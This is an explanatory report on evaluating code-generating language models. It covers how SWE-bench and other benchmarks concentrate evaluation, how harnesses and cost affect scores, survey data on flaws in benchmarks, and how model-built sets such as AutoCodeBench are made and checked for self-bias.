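Between 2024 and early 2026, SWE-bench Verified largely replaced HumanEval as the standard benchmark among the leading laboratories, so their evaluations were still concentrated on a public set of Python problems. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects. Reviewers estimated that an experienced developer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the tasks and more than an hour for only 45.

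Concentration has since weakened, because both companies now report several coding benchmarks. This matters, as GPT-6 Astra's announcement shows:

| Model | DeepSWE v1.1 | FrontierCode 1.1 (main set) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 47.5% | 37.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | 50.9% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.8% | 43.6% | 19.1% |

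Gemini 3.8 Flash nearly ties with GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE but trails it by 39 points on Terminal-Bench. A reader who saw only one of these results would get the wrong idea of how the two models compare.

Some of the variety is less useful than it looks. SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual all take their tasks from the histories of existing projects, so they probably have similar faults. Other benchmarks come from companies with products to sell, such as FrontierCode from Cognition, which also makes the coding agent Devin. Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's internal database tests.

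Benchmarks also still cover a narrow range of software work. Wang and colleagues found that about 61% of 178 code benchmarks concern writing the software itself, compared with 5% for working out what users need and 3% for design. Repository-level tasks include more existing code, but the model usually still starts from a request someone else has written.

Frequent replacement of benchmarks makes progress harder to track. OpenAI used Terminal-Bench 2.0 in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding*, 2025) and version 4.0 nine months later. FrontierCode went from version 1.1 to 2.0 between September and November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 trailed GPT-6 Astra by 2.4 points on the main set of version 1.1 and by 10.4 points on version 2.0. The latest version 2.0 scores in Anthropic's table are 49.1% for Claude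 Fable 5.2, 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

### Computing, environments and agent software

Repository-level tests are expensive to run because a model has to process much more text. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues could afford to test GPT-4 on only a quarter of SWE-bench. They released SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks that are more self-contained, to make testing cheaper and less discouraging for developers of early systems.

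Model comparisons now include cost. GPT-6.2 Sol scored within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). The main difference between the two models is therefore cost, which the score does not measure.

Each task also needs a working copy of an old project, with the right versions of Python and other software. If something is missing, a correct patch can fail. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators tried to prevent this with a new harness that runs each task in a container, a package that holds the software the task needs. Even so, Epoch AI uses only the 484 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that it has validated on its own computers.

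Leaving out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified can matter when models' scores are close. A model that solves 400 of the remaining 484 scores 82.6%. If another group runs all 500 and the model fails the extra 16, it scores 80.0%. That 2.6-point gap is almost half of the progress on the benchmark in the six months before OpenAI abandoned it.

The largest differences come from the agent software, the program that lets a model search files, run commands and revise its work. GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% with an early system that only retrieved files to 28.3% with an agent called CodeR. Epoch AI made major improvements to its agent software in February 2026, so its scores from before and after may not be comparable.

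One solution is to treat the model and its agent software as a single product and name both, as Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) does. On its coding index, GPT-6 Astra scored 67 with OpenAI's Codex, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70 with Anthropic's Claude Code. These scores help someone choose a tool, but they don't show which model would do better with the same software.

Instructions to the model can also differ. On FrontierCode 1.1, OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to avoid unnecessary test files, follow the project's conventions and produce code that was ready to merge. OpenAI says these instructions resemble those in Codex and that it did not tune them for the benchmark. But GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 scored within 0.2 points of each other on the main set, so even a small benefit from the instructions could have changed their order.

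### What short exercises are still useful for

Function-level tasks can still separate models that are too weak for most repository-level ones. In 2023, two versions of SWE-Llama, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, both solved 0.70% of SWE-bench, or about 16 tasks. A benchmark on which nearly every answer fails is as poor at separating models as a saturated one. In the curriculum-learning paper, by contrast, the average score of a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 60.1% to 66.5% on five benchmarks of short problems. Small models have improved since 2023, so this difference between the two kinds of task may now be smaller.

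Short exercises also make it easier to tell why a model fails. On SWE-bench, a model may misread the issue, choose the wrong file, write bad code or produce a patch that doesn't apply. A HumanEval problem removes most of these possibilities. Researchers who want to study one factor, such as the wording of a prompt, can change it and run hundreds of problems cheaply without an agent.

Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand found that model rankings on HumanEval repairs only moderately matched rankings on real SWE-bench bugs. Results from small tasks like HumanEval's therefore need support from larger tasks before anyone applies them to work on whole projects.

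## Datasets that researchers build for their own study

When no public benchmark fits a question, researchers can build their own test set. A new set can match the question closely and contain problems that no model has trained on. But readers can't compare its scores with earlier results, and it can have the same faults as older benchmarks. Language models can now write a whole benchmark with almost no human help. AutoCodeBench is the main example, and people who checked it judged about one problem in eight invalid. Most of the evidence here is academic, but AutoCodeBench comes from the company Tencent.

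### Reasons to build a new set

About one in eight of the studies of bugs in AI-generated code used data that the researchers built themselves, often because the public sets don't cover what they want to study. HumanEval, for example, lacks the cryptography and system code in DOMAINEVAL. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* describes another example, DevBench, which has 1,800 code-completion tasks generated from records of developers' activity that public exercises could not have represented.

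Similarly, a lecturer who wants to know whether a model could pass an introductory course needs to test it on that course's assignments, including the rules about which parts of the language students may use, because a HumanEval score would not show this.

Fear of contamination is also a good reason to build a dataset, especially when studying company models whose training data outsiders can't search. For such models, the guidelines advise researchers to consider collecting new data or altering existing problems.

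### How each step can fail

Under the guidelines, researchers should state exactly what a benchmark measures, such as whether code works or is easy to maintain. Otherwise, the benchmark can also measure something else. For example, if every answer has to be in a particular JSON format, a model that writes good code but formats its answers badly will get a low score. Cao and colleagues closely examined 30 prominent or recent code benchmarks and found that 20% did not specify the ability they tested.

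GitHub, LeetCode and Stack Overflow are convenient sources of problems, but models have probably trained on much of their content. Performance on problems from one practice site may also be a poor guide to performance on the code that people write at work, so the guidelines recommend that researchers explain how they chose their problems and when they collected them.

**Removing duplicates.** Variations on one exercise make a dataset less informative than its size suggests, as with the mathematics problems made from templates. Exact text matching will miss most of these variations.

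**Writing tests.** Researchers can measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run, but tests with high coverage can still miss bugs. The two docstring examples for `has_close_elements` run every line of the buggy program shown earlier, and the program passes both.

If researchers produce a problem's expected outputs by running the reference solution, that solution will pass the tests even when it is wrong. A better check is to have a second person solve the problem from the description alone, which can also reveal requirements the author forgot to write down.

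Other researchers need the prompts, tests and software versions to repeat a study that uses its own dataset. But if these are published, the problems can enter the training data of later models.

### The How2Bench survey

Cao and colleagues turned these concerns into a 55-item checklist called How2Bench and compared it with published practice. Among the 672 code benchmarks in their catalogue, they found these weaknesses:

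| Weakness | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No quality check | 46% |
| No removal of duplicates | 67.1% |
| No regard to contamination | 79.8% |
| No assurance of reliable judgement, such as test coverage | 85% |
| Evaluated only once | 66.1% |
| Prompts not published | 38.2% |

Two people read each paper, and their agreement was good. But they counted any practice a paper did not mention as not done, so some of these figures are probably too high.

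The 85% figure probably leaves out benchmarks that have no tests. Cao and colleagues count 224 benchmarks from 2023 to 2025 that ignored coverage. That is a third of the 672 benchmarks in the catalogue, of which only 257 are scored by passing tests.

They also report that the number of flawed benchmarks is still growing. Much of this growth is due to the larger number of new benchmarks, as the yearly figures show:

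| New benchmarks | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 210 | 316 |
| With manual checks | 84 (40%) | 193 (61%) |
| Publicly released | 169 (80%) | 266 (84%) |
| Ignored test coverage | 77 (37%) | 123 (39%) |

Manual checking has improved a lot and public release a little, but attention to test coverage has not. Newer benchmarks also tend to include results for more models.

To find out why these weaknesses persist, Cao and colleagues surveyed 49 researchers, about half of whom had built a code benchmark. All 49 agreed that a checklist would improve quality, and more than 80% rated 47 of its 55 items important. However, 16% did not know that they should remove faulty or irrelevant data, and over 40% thought it unimportant to record the hardware and software used in an experiment. Others knew that they should take steps such as repeating an experiment, but lacked the time. These percentages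 are rough because the sample is small, and 16% is only about eight people.

The survey covers benchmarks that researchers published for others to use. A test set made for a single study may be worse, because its creators have less reason to polish it, or better, because a person can check 50 problems more carefully than 5,000. None of the reviews discussed here is a similar survey of one-off test sets.

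### How AutoCodeBench works

Writing good problems by hand is slow, so some researchers have models do it. Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCodeBench*, used three DeepSeek models to produce 3,920 problems in 20 programming languages. The process starts with the answer and writes the question last:

1. DeepSeek-V3 takes a piece of real code from GitHub and rewrites it as a self-contained solution.
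2. The same model writes test inputs, up to three for the problem description and at least seven for the hidden tests.
3. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, runs the solution on these inputs and records the outputs. DeepSeek-V3 combines the inputs and outputs into tests.
4. DeepSeek-V3 writes a problem description to match the solution and tests.
5. A weaker model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, attempts each problem ten times. The software discards any problem that it solves every time, which removes about a quarter of the Python problems.
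6. DeepSeek-R1 compares each description with its tests and rejects poor matches. The software then selects problems from a range of categories.

Only six languages go through the whole process. For the other 14, a model translates unused problems from one of the six, for example from Python to Elixir, and the translated problems go through the same filters.

Running the solution prevents the common mistake of a model writing a test with the wrong expected output, but it can't guarantee that the description matches what the solution does. Six professional annotators checked problems in the six original languages and judged 87.6% valid. The most common fault was an incomplete description. For example, some tests used a function name that the description never mentioned.

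The true share of sound problems may be lower. The annotators saw DeepSeek-R1's analysis while they worked, which may have influenced them. They also assumed each description was correct, and they accepted tests that missed some unusual cases. They checked none of the translated problems.

Invalid problems can make a benchmark look harder than it is. In the six checked languages, 66.9% of the problems were solved by at least one model and 33.1% by none. If all the invalid problems were unsolvable, they would account for 12.4 of those 33.1 percentage points.

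The difficulty filter also affects comparisons between languages. In the conference version of the paper, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 86.9% in Elixir and 42.3% in Python, although the Elixir problems are translations of Python ones. They attribute this to DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite being poor at rare languages, so that many easy problems it failed stayed in the benchmark. The scores therefore can't show that a model is better at Elixir than at Python.

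Automatically built datasets still need repairs. Tencent later released *AutoCodeBench-V2*, a set of 1,000 problems refined with leading commercial models. A correction in February 2026 fixed several bugs and raised every model's score, so scores from before and after it are not comparable.

### Whether the model that writes the test has an advantage

DeepSeek models wrote and filtered AutoCodeBench, so they might find its problems easier than other models do. To investigate, Chou and colleagues took 3,600 problems in six languages and scored five models at three stages of construction:

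| Model | Before filtering | Easy problems removed | Poor matches removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9% | 28.7% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.1% | 25.7% | 31.6% |
| o3 | 46.4% | 28.1% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 39.9% | 17.1% | 22.0% |

DeepSeek-V3 wrote the problems but never ranked above third, and it fell behind o3 after the easy problems were removed. DeepSeek-R1 gained the most from the last step, which it carried out itself, but Gemini gained nearly as much. Chou and colleagues conclude that the process may slightly favour DeepSeek models.

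The results support that conclusion for the filters but not for the writing. DeepSeek-V3 wrote every problem used in all three columns of scores, so any advantage from its style or choice of topics would affect all of them. Measuring that advantage would require a comparison with problems from other authors.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, made that comparison for mathematics and language understanding. They had seven models write benchmarks and calculated:

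```
relative score = model's score / average score of the reference models
self-bias      = relative score on the model's own benchmark
                 − relative score on a human-written benchmark
```

If a model scores 60% on its own benchmark and 55% on a human-written one, and the average score on each is 50%, its self-bias is 1.2 − 1.1, or 0.1. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Wrong answers in the answer key caused about two-thirds of it in mathematics and four-fifths in language understanding. A model that makes a mistake when it writes the answer key often makes the same mistake when it takes the test, and its wrong answer then counts as correct.

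AutoCodeBench should be less vulnerable to this, because a computer works out the expected outputs. But DeepSeek-V3 might still interpret a vague problem description the same way when solving it as when writing it. Yuan and colleagues reduced the bias by having several models write problems and check one another's answers. Together with other changes, this raised the correlation with human-written benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833.

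The choice of scorer also affects results. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three models write texts in languages with little online material, such as Bemba, for translation into English. When the model that wrote the texts also scored the translations, it ranked itself first on average. Claude Opus 4 placed itself 0.55 ranks higher than the other two models placed it. When an independent program scored the translations, its advantage on its own texts was only 0.09 ranks.

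Unit tests are more like the independent program than like a model that grades its own work, so there is good reason to expect less bias in code benchmarks than in benchmarks that rely on a model's judgement. However, neither study tested code.

### Private and open test sets

Keeping a test set private is the most direct way to stop it from entering training data. But according to the guidelines, readers then have to trust the people who made it, and someone has to run the models without leaking the problems. This is difficult with company models because researchers must send the prompts to the company's servers, but the tests and reference solutions can stay on the researchers' own computers.

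Private problems are also harder to correct. Outside researchers could find the faulty reference solutions in HumanEval only because OpenAI had published them.

Publishing the test set is usually the better choice for a single study. Readers can check it, and a later leak can't change results the researchers have already recorded. Secrecy matters more for a benchmark that others will use for years.

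As a compromise, the guidelines recommend publishing most of the problems and holding back the rest. If researchers choose the held-back problems at random, the two sets should be about equally difficult. A later model that does much better on the published set was probably trained on it, although a small held-back set can reveal only a large difference.

The guidelines also recommend adding a canary string, a unique marker that researchers can look for in a model's output. If the model reproduces the marker, its training data probably included the benchmark. The method fails if someone copies the problems without the marker.

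### Fit and comparability

A new test set has no published scores, so researchers have to run every competing method themselves. They may run the others badly, since they know their own method best.

Researchers who build their own test set can more easily favour their method, even without meaning to, because they decide which problems to include and which to drop as faulty. They can guard against this by finalising the set before trying the method on it, or by asking people outside the project to write the problems.

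Under the guidelines, researchers may create new benchmarks but should give a strong justification for them. If they adapt an existing one, they should document the changes and, where feasible, report scores on both versions.

### A shared benchmark beside a new dataset

Many studies can avoid choosing between fit and comparability by using both kinds of test. Suppose a team wants to know whether a model writes better data-cleaning scripts for hospital researchers if it first lists unusual inputs. The team could proceed as follows:

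1. Define the skill and the rules for choosing tasks before trying the method.
2. Ask hospital researchers for 200 tasks and have a second person solve each one from its description. Publish 150 and hold back 50.
3. Choose a shared benchmark with related tasks that the models still often fail. BigCodeBench might suit small models, because its tasks use many libraries.
4. Run a plain prompt and the new method on both sets, with the same models, harness and number of attempts. Include at least one open model so that others can repeat the work.
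5. Repeat the runs and sort the failures by cause.

Here are some invented results:

| | Plain prompt | New method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared benchmark | 50% | 52% | 2 points |
| New dataset | 40% | 50% | 10 points |

The plain-prompt score on the shared benchmark lets the team check its set-up. If other researchers have reported 65% for the same model and settings, the team should look for a fault in its harness before trusting its other results. Readers can use the 2-point gain to compare the method with others on familiar tasks.

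The 10-point gain supports the claim that the method helps with data-cleaning tasks like the ones these hospital researchers supplied, but it does not show that the method helps with medical software in general.

A claim that the method helps more with data cleaning than with other code depends on the 8-point difference between the two gains. That difference is less certain than either gain because it includes the sampling error of both. The two sets may also differ in difficulty or wording, so data cleaning itself may not explain the difference.

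If the gains were the other way round, the team would have no good reason to recommend the method to hospitals, however well it did on the shared benchmark.

Chou and colleagues used this design in a 2026 paper. They made about 37,000 problems in the same way as AutoCodeBench, removed the easy ones and trained two Qwen2.5-Coder models on the rest. They then tested both models on AutoCodeBench and three benchmarks from other teams. One of these, FullStackBench, covers many programming languages, as McEval does.

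| Benchmark | 7B model, before and after | 32B model, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AutoCodeBench | 22.5% → 28.9% | 35.8% → 41.9% |
| FullStackBench | 41.1% → 47.7% | 57.1% → 58.7% |
| McEval | 57.2% → 63.1% | 64.5% → 69.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 18.3% → 17.7% | 24.0% → 30.3% |

Judged by AutoCodeBench alone, the training seems to have helped both models about equally. But some of that gain may come from learning how DeepSeek-V3 words its problems and tests. The gains on FullStackBench and McEval are better evidence that the models improved at programming in many languages, because other people made those benchmarks.

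The LiveCodeBench percentages fit a set of 175 problems, so the smaller model solved one fewer after training and the larger one solved 11 more. On contest problems, the training may therefore have helped the larger model, but there is no sign that it helped the smaller one.
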